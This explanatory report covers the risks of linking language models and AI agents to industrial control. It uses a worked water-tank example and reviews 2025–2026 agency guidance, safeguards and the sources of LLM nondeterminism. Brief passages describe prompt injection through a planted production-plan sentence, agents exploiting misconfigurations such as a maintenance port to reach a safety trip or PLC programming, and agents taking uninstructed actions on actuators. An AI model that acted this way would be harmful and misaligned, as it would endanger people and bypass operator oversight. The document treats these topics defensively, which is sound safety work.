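# Language models and AI agents in industrial control: random outputs, autonomous action and the limits of safeguards

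## Industrial control systems, language models and agents

Industrial control systems are the computers, sensors, valves and motors that run physical processes such as water treatment, power generation and chemical production. They are a type of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Engineers build these systems to respond predictably. Some companies and researchers now connect them to large language models (LLMs), machine-learning systems that generate text. They also connect them to AI agents, programs that use an LLM to choose actions and then carry them out.

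Two properties of language models and AI agents fit poorly with predictable equipment. In joint guidance from December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies noted that LLM engineers usually build in randomness, so the same input may produce different responses. They also described AI agents as software that can initiate actions autonomously. Either property can occur without the other. A chatbot's answers may vary, but they don't move a valve until somebody acts on them. Conventional controllers already move valves without human approval, but they don't use randomness to decide when. Most of the difficulty comes from combining the two properties in one system.

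### A tank and its controller

Liquid enters the tank through an inlet valve, which can be set anywhere between closed and fully open, and leaves through a pump that feeds the next piece of equipment. A sensor measures the level. The figures in this example are invented. The tank is 4 metres tall with a floor area of 2 square metres. The fully open valve admits 20 litres a second, and the pump normally draws 10. The operators want to keep the level at 2.0 metres, a target called the setpoint. A separate device, the high-level trip, shuts off the inflow if the level reaches 3.6 metres.

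A programmable logic controller (PLC) holds the level. It is an industrial computer that runs one fixed program in a repeated cycle, typically every few tens of milliseconds. In each cycle it reads and stores its inputs, runs the program on the stored values, and writes the results to its outputs, here the position of the valve. An engineer can therefore work out the longest possible delay between a change in level and the valve's response. The same readings, together with the same values stored from earlier cycles, give the same output.

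The usual calculation inside the cycle is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the error, the setpoint minus the measured level, and u is the valve opening in percent. With Kp at 100 percent per metre, a level of 1.8 metres gives an error of 0.2 metres and a proportional contribution of 20 percent. With that term alone, the level would settle at 1.5 metres, short of its target, because the valve has to stay half open to match the pump's 10 litres a second, and a proportional term of 50 percent requires an error of half a metre. The integral term adds up the error over time and keeps opening the valve until the gap has closed. The derivative term responds to the speed of change and damps overshoot. Engineers tune the loop by choosing the three constants.

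### Layers, screens and the safety system

PID loops of this kind make up the regulatory layer, the fast automatic controllers that hold process variables at their setpoints. Above it, the slower supervisory layer determines the setpoints and operating modes. Suppose the day's plan has the pump drawing 25 litres a second for ten minutes at noon. The inlet can supply only 20 litres a second, so the tank will lose 3,000 litres and its level will fall by 1.5 metres, from 2.0 to 0.5. The pump draws air below 0.6 metres, so a person or a program should raise the setpoint to about 2.8 metres beforehand.

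In a small plant an operator enters the setpoints, while in a larger one a supervisory controller sends them to the field controllers. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the reference work of the US standards institute NIST, describes the larger arrangement for refineries and power stations, and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for supervisory and lower-level loops. Operators work through a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that displays levels, trends and alarms and lets them enter a new setpoint.

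The screen shows only the sensor's reading. If the sensor sticks at 1.8 metres, the error in the PID calculation stays at 0.2 metres, and the integral term grows until the valve is fully open. The display still shows a steady 1.8 metres while the true level rises 5 millimetres a second, going from 2.0 metres to 3.6 in a little over five minutes.

The high-level trip exists for such cases. It is a small safety instrumented system, separate from the main controls, that brings a process to a safe state when a dangerous limit is reached. It has its own level sensor, logic and shut-off valve, so the stuck sensor does not affect it. Functional safety standards grade these systems by safety integrity level, according to how reliably they must work. Stouffer and colleagues report that engineers historically kept safety systems physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system,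 but that some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in one device. Combining them may let a single fault, or a single piece of software with write access, reach both.

Engineers place all this equipment on a map called the Purdue model. The descriptions below follow the version in the nine agencies' guidance.

| Level | What belongs there | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Level sensor, inlet valve |
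| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The operator's screen and setpoint entry |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian, a database of past measurements |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Production planning, including the noon order |

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant, while predictive machine-learning models are more common at levels 0 to 3. An agent that changes the tank's setpoint acts below the levels typical for LLMs, because its commands end at level 1.

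### From text to action

An LLM takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every fragment (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one fragment, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Given the tank's readings and the noon order, the model might produce the sentence "Raise the setpoint to 2.8 metres." On another run the figure might be 2.7, or 28. The same procedure generates the number and the words around it, and it doesn't use a mass balance of the tank unless other software supplies one.

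A sentence cannot open a valve. An agent adds the missing part: Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define AI agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models, operate within an environment and take actions in it. Developers call the functions that carry out those actions tools. For the tank, the loop runs like this:

1. Observe. The program calls a reading tool and puts the result into the model's input: level 2.0 metres, valve at 50 percent, heavy draw planned for noon.
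2. Decide. The model generates text in an agreed format that names a tool and a value, for example "set setpoint, 2.8".
3. Call the tool. Ordinary code recognises the format and sends the command to the PLC.
4. Observe again. The program reads the new level, 2.3 metres and rising, adds it to the model's input, and the loop returns to the second step.

The loop ends when the model generates an answer without a tool call or when it reaches a limit on steps or time. Everything the tools return becomes input for the next decision, so an early misreading can carry over into later rounds. So can text that an outsider has planted in a document the agent reads, such as the production plan. Security researchers call this prompt injection if the text makes the model follow instructions its operator did not give.

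Because ordinary code makes the call in step 3, developers can decide what the agent can access independently of how good the model is. Feng and colleagues distinguish agency, which grows with the tools an agent has, from autonomy, the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. An agent that only reads the tank's sensor, continuously and unsupervised, has a lot of autonomy but almost no means of doing damage. Another might have access to every valve on the site but wait for an operator's approval before each action.

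### Four degrees of authority

At the lowest degree, the agent's tools can only read data. It can fetch the level history and write a summary of the night shift.

An advising agent displays "Raise the setpoint to 2.8 metres before noon" beside the operator's screen. If the operator agrees, they enter the number by hand. A wrong number from the agent can therefore affect the tank only if a person enters it.

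When the agent proposes an action for approval, the software prepares the command and the operator accepts or rejects it. This is a bigger change from advice than it looks, because the operator no longer enters the value deliberately and can approve the command with one click.

At the fourth degree, the agent changes the setpoint itself, and the operator learns of the change from the screen or the log. How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to change. If it writes setpoints, the PID loop still handles second-by-second control, but if it writes valve positions, it has replaced the regulatory layer.

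*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales like this back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. The nearest recent match is in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), whose first four levels are observing, recommending, acting after approval, and acting alone within bounds. A fifth level covers agents that delegate authority to other agents. The paper does not claim that its levels are universal.

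Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user. At their "approver" level, the agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a consequential action that needs a signature, so it can take other actions without approval. They list as an open problem how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential. On the tank, a rule in the code can hold every setpoint change until an operator accepts it. If the model is instead instructed to request approval for important changes, the safeguard works only when the model's output classifies the change correctly.

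### Where the safeguards sit

Bounding means limiting which values or actions can reach the equipment, whatever the model outputs. It is applied at the end of the path, between the tool call and the controller. The PLC program might accept setpoints from 1.0 to 3.0 metres and refuse everything else, including the 28. Withholding a tool is also bounding, because an agent without a command for disabling the high-level trip cannot issue one.

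A setpoint of 1.8 metres is within those limits but still wrong on this day, because the noon draw would lower the tank to 0.3 metres. Catching this requires error-checking between the decision and the tool call, which tests each output against rules, a simulation or a proof and rejects any that fail. For the tank, the check could use a digital twin, a simulation of that specific plant, to run the next hour with the proposed setpoint and reject it if the level would fall below 0.6 metres.

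The simulation in turn depends on the data it gets from engineers and databases. If a maintenance crew has opened a hatch at 2.5 metres and nobody has recorded it, a proposed level of 2.8 metres passes the check and floods the crew's work area. An operator may know about the hatch. Human approval, which requires a person to accept a proposed action before it is carried out, belongs after the error-check and before the tool call, so that people review only proposals that have passed the check. The bound still comes last, so that it also protects against mistakes in the approval software.

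Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built much of this sequence in simulation but left out human approval. They used an LLM to propose recovery actions after equipment faults in two plants (a set of connected mixing tanks and a chemical reactor under PID control). A simulator ran each proposal, fixed rules compared the outcome with the plant's limits, and a rejected proposal went back to the model with the reason. If no proposal passed in time, a safety system took over. On the mixing tanks, the lightweight model GPT-4.1-mini completed all 60 runs, while GPT-4o-mini, also lightweight, completed 51.

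The weaker model never left out a pump or valve that the recovery needed, but it switched on equipment that it should have left alone. With a degraded pump, such errors made up 71 of its 184 activations. The researchers' remedy is to restrict the model to the actuators that the chosen recovery path allows. Checking and retrying was less effective, correcting only 44 percent of the degraded-pump runs that needed it. These figures are rough because each fault was run only ten times. Still, rejecting a bad action does not produce a good one, so the plant needs a fallback to run on in the meantime.

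### Why a plant differs from an office

Mistakes in office software can usually be undone. Someone who overwrites a file, for example, can restore the previous night's backup. Mistakes in industrial control can have physical effects that software cannot reverse. If a wrong setpoint makes a tank overflow, changing it back to 2.0 metres stops further inflow but does not recover the liquid that has spilled onto the floor or into a river. Similarly, a log of who mixed two chemicals does not reverse their reaction.

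The physical process sets the deadlines for control. If the outlet blocks while the valve is fully open, the level rises 10 millimetres a second. A PLC with a 50-millisecond cycle responds before the level has risen more than about a millimetre. In the mixing-tank experiments of Vyas and colleagues, a single planning or action decision took 2 to 3 seconds and a whole run averaged 33 to 41 seconds, during which the level in this tank would rise 33 to 41 centimetres. From a setpoint of 2.8 metres, the level reaches the trip point in 80 seconds. Human approval must also fit within those 80 seconds. Stouffer and colleagues call human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but they observe that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements of control reliably.

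Industrial systems are also harder to switch off safely than office computers. Restarting an office computer takes a few minutes, but Stouffer and colleagues rule out rebooting as a usual remedy in OT, where owners often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Shutting the tank's inlet prevents an overflow, but the pump keeps drawing 10 litres a second and starts to take in air less than five minutes later. If the tank supplies cooling water to a reactor, shutting the inlet to make the tank safe creates a hazard for the reactor.

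An operator who disconnects an AI system therefore needs the conventional controller, the last accepted setting or a manual procedure to fall back on. If the agent only adjusted setpoints, the PID loop keeps holding the level at the last setpoint it received. If the agent moved the valve itself, engineers must have built and tested a PID loop beforehand and kept it ready to take over while the level is changing.

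## What nine agencies advised in December 2025, and what plants use

The Purdue table and the definition of AI agents used above come from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. Its guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and waterworks, is voluntary. It names the oil company BP and five network and security companies as contributors, but no maker of industrial controllers.

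Before discussing safeguards, CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to consider whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established technology already meets the need. NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the co-authors, advises in its summary that owners integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The tank from the previous section probably wouldn't justify using AI, because its noon draw appears in the day's plan as a number, and an ordinary supervisory program can work out the shortfall and raise the setpoint. An LLM adds something only when the information arrives in a form that such a program cannot read, such as a maintenance crew's handwritten note about an open hatch.

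### Why the agencies exclude language models from safety decisions

The document's strongest judgement appears in a table of ten risks, where CISA and ASD's ACSC write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments." This is because, they say, AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and it can hallucinate, misinforming operators with a plausible but false response.

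The agencies mention randomness where they define LLMs, but they don't give it as one of their reasons, and none of the ten risks concerns a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of next word is. But a model that misreads a decimal point and proposes 28 metres would then propose 28 metres every time. Repeatable errors are easier to find in testing, but the agencies' objection still applies to them in full.

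"Safety" in the document means functional safety, the protection of people and property from the physical process. The agencies do not define a "safety decision". Whether to shut the tank's inlet at 3.6 metres is clearly one. Raising the setpoint to 2.8 metres looks like a production decision, but it becomes a safety decision when a crew is working at the open hatch. The advice could be read as keeping LLMs away from the high-level trip only, or from every setpoint that could hurt someone if it were wrong, which in many plants is most of them.

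The agencies make no matching exclusion for agents. They recommend error-checking to keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds, and in their examples, agents improve business workflows. For uses closer to the equipment, they mostly list detection and forecasting, such as spotting early signs of a fault or estimating when a machine will need maintenance. They also describe small pre-trained models that come nearer to control, which run on modern PLCs and help to balance loads or maintain a known safe state.

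### Sending data out without letting commands in

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer what they call push-based or brokered architectures. For the tank, a program inside the plant network would open an outbound connection and send the level, valve position and pump flow to a staging buffer, a server that holds the data for the AI system to read and for staff to audit. The AI system would have no standing connection into the plant, so an attacker who took it over could see the tank's readings but would have no open route to the PLC.

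This protects the controller from commands sent over the network, but not from a wrong recommendation that an operator reads and types in. It also does not protect the data once they have left. The agencies warn that network and logic diagrams stay useful to attackers for years, and that measurements used in training may remain in the model.

The arrangement suits an agent that reads or advises. An agent that sends commands, with or without approval, needs a connection back into the plant's systems. The agencies do not forbid this, but they want any new connection to pass through the plant's existing controlled gateways, and they advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Their two worked examples both concern predictive maintenance, so neither shows how to do this. In one, a fictional company wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails, to cut downtime by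 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. In the other, the AI has read-only access to plant data. Thirty days gives an engineer time to inspect the generator, but the document has no worked example for an operator who may have only a minute or two to assess a proposed setpoint.

### Intervention points, fallback thresholds and logs

For AI systems that only make recommendations, the agencies suggest using the plant's existing change-management process, in which staff review and record a modification before making it. They urge more caution with systems that influence control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they propose using a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor, or a change in the state of the process to trigger human intervention.

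In the tank example, the agent could lose its write access when the level passes 3.0 metres, when a second level sensor disagrees with the main one by more than 10 centimetres, or when the plant switches from normal running to draining. An operator would then have to restore access. Comparing the two sensors would reveal the stuck sensor described earlier, which an approver could not detect if all the evidence on the screen came from that sensor.

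CISA and ASD's ACSC also want thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control, either conventional automation or manual operation, and want staff to add the AI system's failures to existing safety procedures. The document leaves the reader to calculate these thresholds. In the blocked-outlet example, the level rises 10 millimetres a second. If the fallback is a PID loop that takes over within one PLC cycle, the handover can happen very close to the trip level. If the fallback is an operator who needs 60 seconds to notice the problem and close the valve, the level rises 0.6 metres in that time, so the handover must begin at 3.0 metres or below to stay clear of the trip at 3.6. With an operator who needs two minutes, it must begin at 2.4 metres. That is lower than the 2.8 metres required before the noon draw, so the plant needs either an automatic fallback or a different way of preparing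 for noon.

The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to take over manually when it fails. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

The last of these measures is to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of ordinary machines and users. If an agent uses an operator's account, its entry of 28 metres will be logged as the operator's. An approved proposal needs two log entries, one for the agent that proposed the value and one for the person who accepted it. Logging doesn't stop operators from accepting bad proposals, but it lets the plant count how often they do, and without that count the plant can't tell whether its approval step works.

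### The numbers the agencies leave to the plant

The document contains no figure for how reliable a check has to be. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to know the expected rates of false positives and false negatives, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of real problems.

When dangerous proposals are rare, even an accurate check can reject mostly sound ones. Suppose the agent proposes a setpoint every five minutes, about 105,000 times a year, and one proposal in a thousand is dangerous. A check that catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones stops about 104 a year and misses about one. If it also rejects 2 percent of the sound proposals, it produces about 2,100 false rejections a year, roughly twenty for every correct one. Operators who review the rejections will soon expect them to be mistaken. Whether one missed dangerous proposal a year is tolerable depends on the remaining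 protections, in this case the PLC's limits and the high-level trip.

The agencies also set no minimum time that an approver must be given. They ask for human involvement in "critical" operations and for "adequate" transparency, but don't say how a plant should recognise a critical operation or what the approver must see. They call it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions would be good enough for OT.

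Leaving out a number is defensible, since no single one could work for both a water tank and a power grid. The agencies point out that timing requirements differ greatly between sectors, that existing international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure demands. Still, two plants could both follow the advice while one used a check that misses one in ten dangerous proposals and the other a check that misses one in ten thousand.

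### What officials added in 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a NIST concept note dated 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a profile that will adapt NIST's general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The profile will address stringent requirements, including deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Some of the note's examples pair a learned component with a predictable one, such as autonomous robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers.

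The note leaves open whether the AI model itself must behave deterministically or only the system around it. This matters greatly for LLMs. If an LLM sets the tank's setpoint and the PLC rejects anything above 3.0 metres, the limit is applied deterministically, but the LLM could still pick 2.7 metres one time and 2.8 the next. This design would be allowed only if the requirement applies to the limits and not to the model.

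Six of the nine agencies gave stricter advice on agents in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The guide covers IT environments and refers readers to the December document for governance in OT, so it does not formally settle what an agent may do in a plant. But it would be odd to allow an agent more freedom in a plant than in an IT environment.

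ASD's ACSC and its partners also discuss variable output more fully than the December document did. They explain that agents may act differently on identical prompts because of random model behaviour, differences in the context the model receives, or changing inputs from the environment. Lowering the sampling temperature reduces only the first of these. The agencies consider the variation an accountability risk because it makes an agent's actions harder to reproduce and vouch for.

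Several of the guide's recommendations carry over to the tank:

- System designers or operators, and not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. This removes the difficulty that Feng and colleagues raised about agents judging for themselves which actions are consequential.
- Software should check permissions each time an agent acts. The agencies have in mind an attacker who exploits an outdated permission, but the same fault can occur without one: at 8 a.m. a setpoint of 2.8 metres is acceptable, at 10 a.m. a crew opens the hatch, and the morning's permission still stands.
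- In uncertain situations, an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. In an office this is usually harmless. On the tank, an agent that stops before noon leaves the setpoint too low for the heavy draw, and if nobody answers, the pump takes in air.

The guide ends by advising readers to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Its examples of actions that need approval are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, but each plant has to draw up its own list.

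In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence" agents. An executive order of 29 September had told US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov reported in *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. It attributes the new problems in preparing for incidents to agents' "nondeterministic nature and capacity for autonomous action", two properties that also make agents awkward to use in a plant.

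The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. One of their examples is manipulating physical actuators without authorisation. They exclude actions that result from prompt injection, because they count the attacker's text as an instruction. If an agent opens the tank's valve against its operator's rules while pursuing its task, that can be a control incident. If it opens the valve because somebody planted a sentence in the production plan, the agencies would not treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident. Water spills in both cases, so a plant's own reporting should probably cover both.

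NIST and its partners also advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Withholding the command that disables the high-level trip is therefore enough only if the agent has no other route to the trip, such as a maintenance port that is on the same network and still has its default password. An agent could also get around a limit inside the PLC if it can reach the software that reprograms the PLC.

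In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants from government, industry and academia. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide and is considering a separate part on malfunctions and unintended actions. None of these documents gives a figure for how long an approver needs.

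### What commercial assistants may do

The best-known commercial products have much less authority than the agents in these warnings. *Recent Advances in PLC Programming Using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Mező and Jacsó, 2026) traces them to the 2023 Hannover trade fair, where Siemens and Microsoft presented ideas for a generative AI assistant. Siemens publicly launched its Industrial Copilot at the 2024 fair, using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Rockwell Automation introduced a copilot in 2024 and Schneider Electric did so in May 2025, both with Microsoft.

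Mező and Jacsó describe these copilots as supportive tools and downloadable plug-ins rather than integrated autonomous control agents. The copilots summarise documents, analyse control logic and suggest changes to it, so they are readers and advisers on the scale of authority set out earlier. The review dates from the end of 2025, and vendors may have given some products more authority since then.

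A model that only advises can still affect the plant for a long time. If an engineer accepts its suggested change to the control logic and loads it into the PLC, the PLC will run that change in every cycle until somebody replaces it. The random sampling happens only when the model generates the change, so engineers can test the fixed program before loading it. Language models that write PLC code therefore need different safeguards from a model that issues a new setpoint every few minutes.

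Vendors may sell AI that does more than give advice. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect increasingly sophisticated "intelligent devices" with AI capabilities for engineering and modifying control, and they note that some OT devices already contain AI that may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to negotiate contract terms covering AI in the products they buy. Vendors should say where the product uses AI and where the models run, and should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should control when AI features are switched on or off.

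A year to the day after the December guidance, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) gave a more worried account of adoption in *Load-Bearing*. The three policy researchers argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid and other critical functions, and that it is being adopted faster than people can guard against its risks. They expect AI gradually to displace human labour, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time. They are writing about AI in general, including forecasting and optimisation models, so their warning is compatible with the review's picture of cautious copilots and is not evidence that language models already operate the grid.

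### Learned controllers that are not language models

Machine-learning systems have run real equipment without an operator approving each action, and the two best-known cases predate the agencies' advice. Each controller chooses among numerical settings for one narrow task and generates no text, so the cases show what autonomous action involves without the added difficulty of turning sentences into commands.

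From 2016, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018 the companies announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints.

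Google applied several safeguards to this choice. The software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits set by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the site to its conventional rules. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent.

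Most of this matches what the nine agencies recommended seven years later: limits at the equipment, a conventional fallback and a way for people to exit AI control. The main difference is that DeepMind's model ran in the cloud and sent commands into the facility, and the agencies prefer that owners avoid such inbound traffic. This makes the second check, inside the local control system, more important, because it still applies if the cloud system or the connection fails.

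For 35 days in January and February 2022, software from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, controlled a distillation column at a plant of the chemical company JSR. A distillation column is a tower that separates liquids by boiling. The software used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the best score over time. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional PID control had not coped with this part of the process. The AI had to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible for heating.

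In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had adopted the system for regular use after about a year of operation. The companies reported that it used about 40 percent less steam than manual control.

A data centre that leaves AI control returns to automatic rules, which do not degrade with disuse. The column had no satisfactory automatic controller, so its natural fallback is for operators to control the valves themselves, and they get less practice at this the longer the AI runs well.

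## How often one request gives different answers

DeepMind's cooling software picked the settings it ranked best, whereas a language model's output is usually drawn at random, with higher-scored options more likely to be chosen. The model's scores and the sampling temperature determine how often the draw produces something other than the top option.

### A valve command drawn at random

Suppose an agent moves the tank's inlet valve directly and decides every five minutes whether to open it, close it or hold it where it is. The model gives "open" a score of 4, "close" a score of 2 and "hold" a score of 1. The software converts the scores into probabilities with this formula:

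p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of option i and T is the temperature. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which total 64.7, so "open" has a probability of 0.84.

In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the draw as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1. In the valve example, "open" covers 0 to 0.844, "close" covers 0.844 to 0.958, and "hold" covers the rest. An algorithm called a pseudo-random number generator supplies a number, and 0.90 would close the valve. The generator starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series of numbers. Software can therefore repeat a "random" draw exactly if somebody has saved the seed and nothing else has changed.

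A day contains 288 five-minute decisions. If the scores stay the same and the draws are independent, the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | "open" | "close" | "hold" | Choices other than "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | about 107 a day |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | about 45 a day |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | about 6 a day |
| 0.2 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | about one in 76 days |

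A single mistaken "close" can cause trouble because it shuts the inlet, and the pump starts to take in air before the next decision.

An agent needs several draws to write each setpoint, because the software picks the number piece by piece. After the digit 2, the next piece might be a decimal point or the digit 8. If the decimal point scores 6 and the 8 scores 1, a draw at T = 1 picks the 8 about once in 150 times. That makes roughly two setpoints of 28 metres a day. The PLC's upper limit of 3.0 metres blocks those, but not a 2.3 that should have been 2.8.

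In a running plant the scores would change during the day, because each command changes the level and becomes part of the model's later input. Hydari and Iqbal point out that one different token (a fragment of text) can lead to a different tool call and then a different course of events. After a mistaken "close", the falling level may raise the score of "open" and lead the model to correct the mistake, or the mistake may make a second one more likely.

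### Repeatable but wrong

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually treats this setting as a special case and picks the option with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. The valve then gets the command "open" all 288 times.

At T = 0, the model answers "open" even when the outlet has blocked and the tank is filling, if "open" still has the highest score. From 2.0 metres, the level reaches the trip in less than three minutes. At T = 1, the model would have had an 11 percent chance of closing the valve by luck. An output can be repeatable, meaning the same input always produces it, without being correct for the state of the plant. Lowering the temperature improves control only where the model's top choice is better than its alternatives. Researchers have tested the effect of temperature on a language model supervising a distillation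 column.

Developers may want randomness because greedy decoding, which takes the locally most likely token at every step, can make long texts repetitive. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, add that creative work benefits from variety. Variety can also help in a plant, provided that a simulator checks every proposal, because another draw may pass if the first one fails. A greedy model given exactly the same input will normally repeat the failed proposal. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, the software changed the input by adding the reason for the rejection.

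Developers can keep some variety and still remove unlikely options before the draw. In top-p sampling, the software keeps the most probable options until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the valve example keeps "open" and "close" but loses "hold", which would be the safest command when the inflow matches the pump. Top-p sampling is therefore a poor substitute for bounding, because it removes options for being improbable, regardless of their effect on the tank.

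### A thousand identical requests at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times.

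All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This first difference was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City and both answers are true. But every later token depends on the text before it, and the answers split further, into 80 versions in total.

The cause is how computers add numbers. They store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of these additions for every token. The effect on the scores is usually tiny, but it can reverse the order of two options with nearly equal scores.

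The researchers found that the order of the additions varies with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. The software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches to keep the processor busy. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, although none of their text reaches the user's request. A common explanation had been that the order varies because the many cores of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times. The researchers found that this does not happen in the normal running of a language model, where the same calculation on the same data gives the same result down to the last bit.

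For a short valve command with scores of 4, 2 and 1, rounding would practically never change the outcome. The risk grows with the length of the output. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, then repeated them under normal server load and compared outputs of 512 tokens. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some outputs matched completely. After the first difference, most had almost no further matching stretch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* lists the number and version of the graphics processors among the causes and finds that the effects are most pronounced in reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before answering. An agent that generates two pages of reasoning before each setpoint has many more places to diverge than one that outputs only the number.

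### The repair, and what it costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that they add in the same order for every batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower. In a test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the original software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first rewritten version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60 percent longer than the original.

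SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer modes based on this idea. The SGLang team announced its version in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Estimates of the slowdown vary with the load and the hardware. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34 percent, while Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown. When only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang used the slower routines for all eleven, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415.

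Gond and colleagues propose generating text at full speed and then recalculating it in fixed-size blocks. If a token doesn't match, the software goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of their requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) instead uses scheduling and padding to get repeatable results from the fast standard routines.

The slowdown from running a model in deterministic mode matters to a company that serves thousands of users, but much less for controlling the tank. A decision that takes a few seconds could take twice as long and still fit easily into a five-minute interval. A plant that runs the model on its own server can switch on deterministic mode, while one that rents a model over the internet depends on what the provider offers.

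Switching on a deterministic mode may not be enough to make a model's output repeatable. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fixed model and installation gave bit-for-bit identical scores at every position in the output when the prompt and the starting state of the random generator stayed the same. They varied the batch size and three other things that servers change to save time, such as whether the software reuses stored results from an earlier request. On Llama-3.1-8B, both deterministic set-ups of vLLM and one of SGLang's two passed every comparison. SGLang's other set-up matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text generated token by token and the same text processed in one go. On Gemma3-4B, all four set-ups failed some comparisons in every category.

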